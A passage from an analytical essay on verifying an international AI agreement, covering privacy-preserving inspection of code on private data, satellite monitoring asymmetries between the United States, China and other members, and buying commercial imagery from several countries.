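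Hashes and sealed checking facilities could reduce this exposure considerably. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without showing the data to one another. But all three wanted the demonstration to succeed, whereas a test between rivals would have to assume that each side was trying to steal from the other or deceive it.

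The last objection is that outside monitoring favours states with good satellites. A country without them would have to accept American or Chinese accusations on trust, and the draft guarantees information to those two that it does not guarantee to other members. France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency in 1978, but neither superpower supported it. Such a system would be easier to set up now, because the commission could buy commercial images and show them to every member. A seller's government could cut off the supply, as the United States briefly did to Ukraine, so the commission should buy from companies in several countries.

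Even with equal access to images, the United States would be more exposed than China, because far more is already public about American data centres than about Chinese ones. Detailed declarations would reduce that difference, but China would give up more secrecy than the United States, as the Soviet Union would have done under Open Skies.
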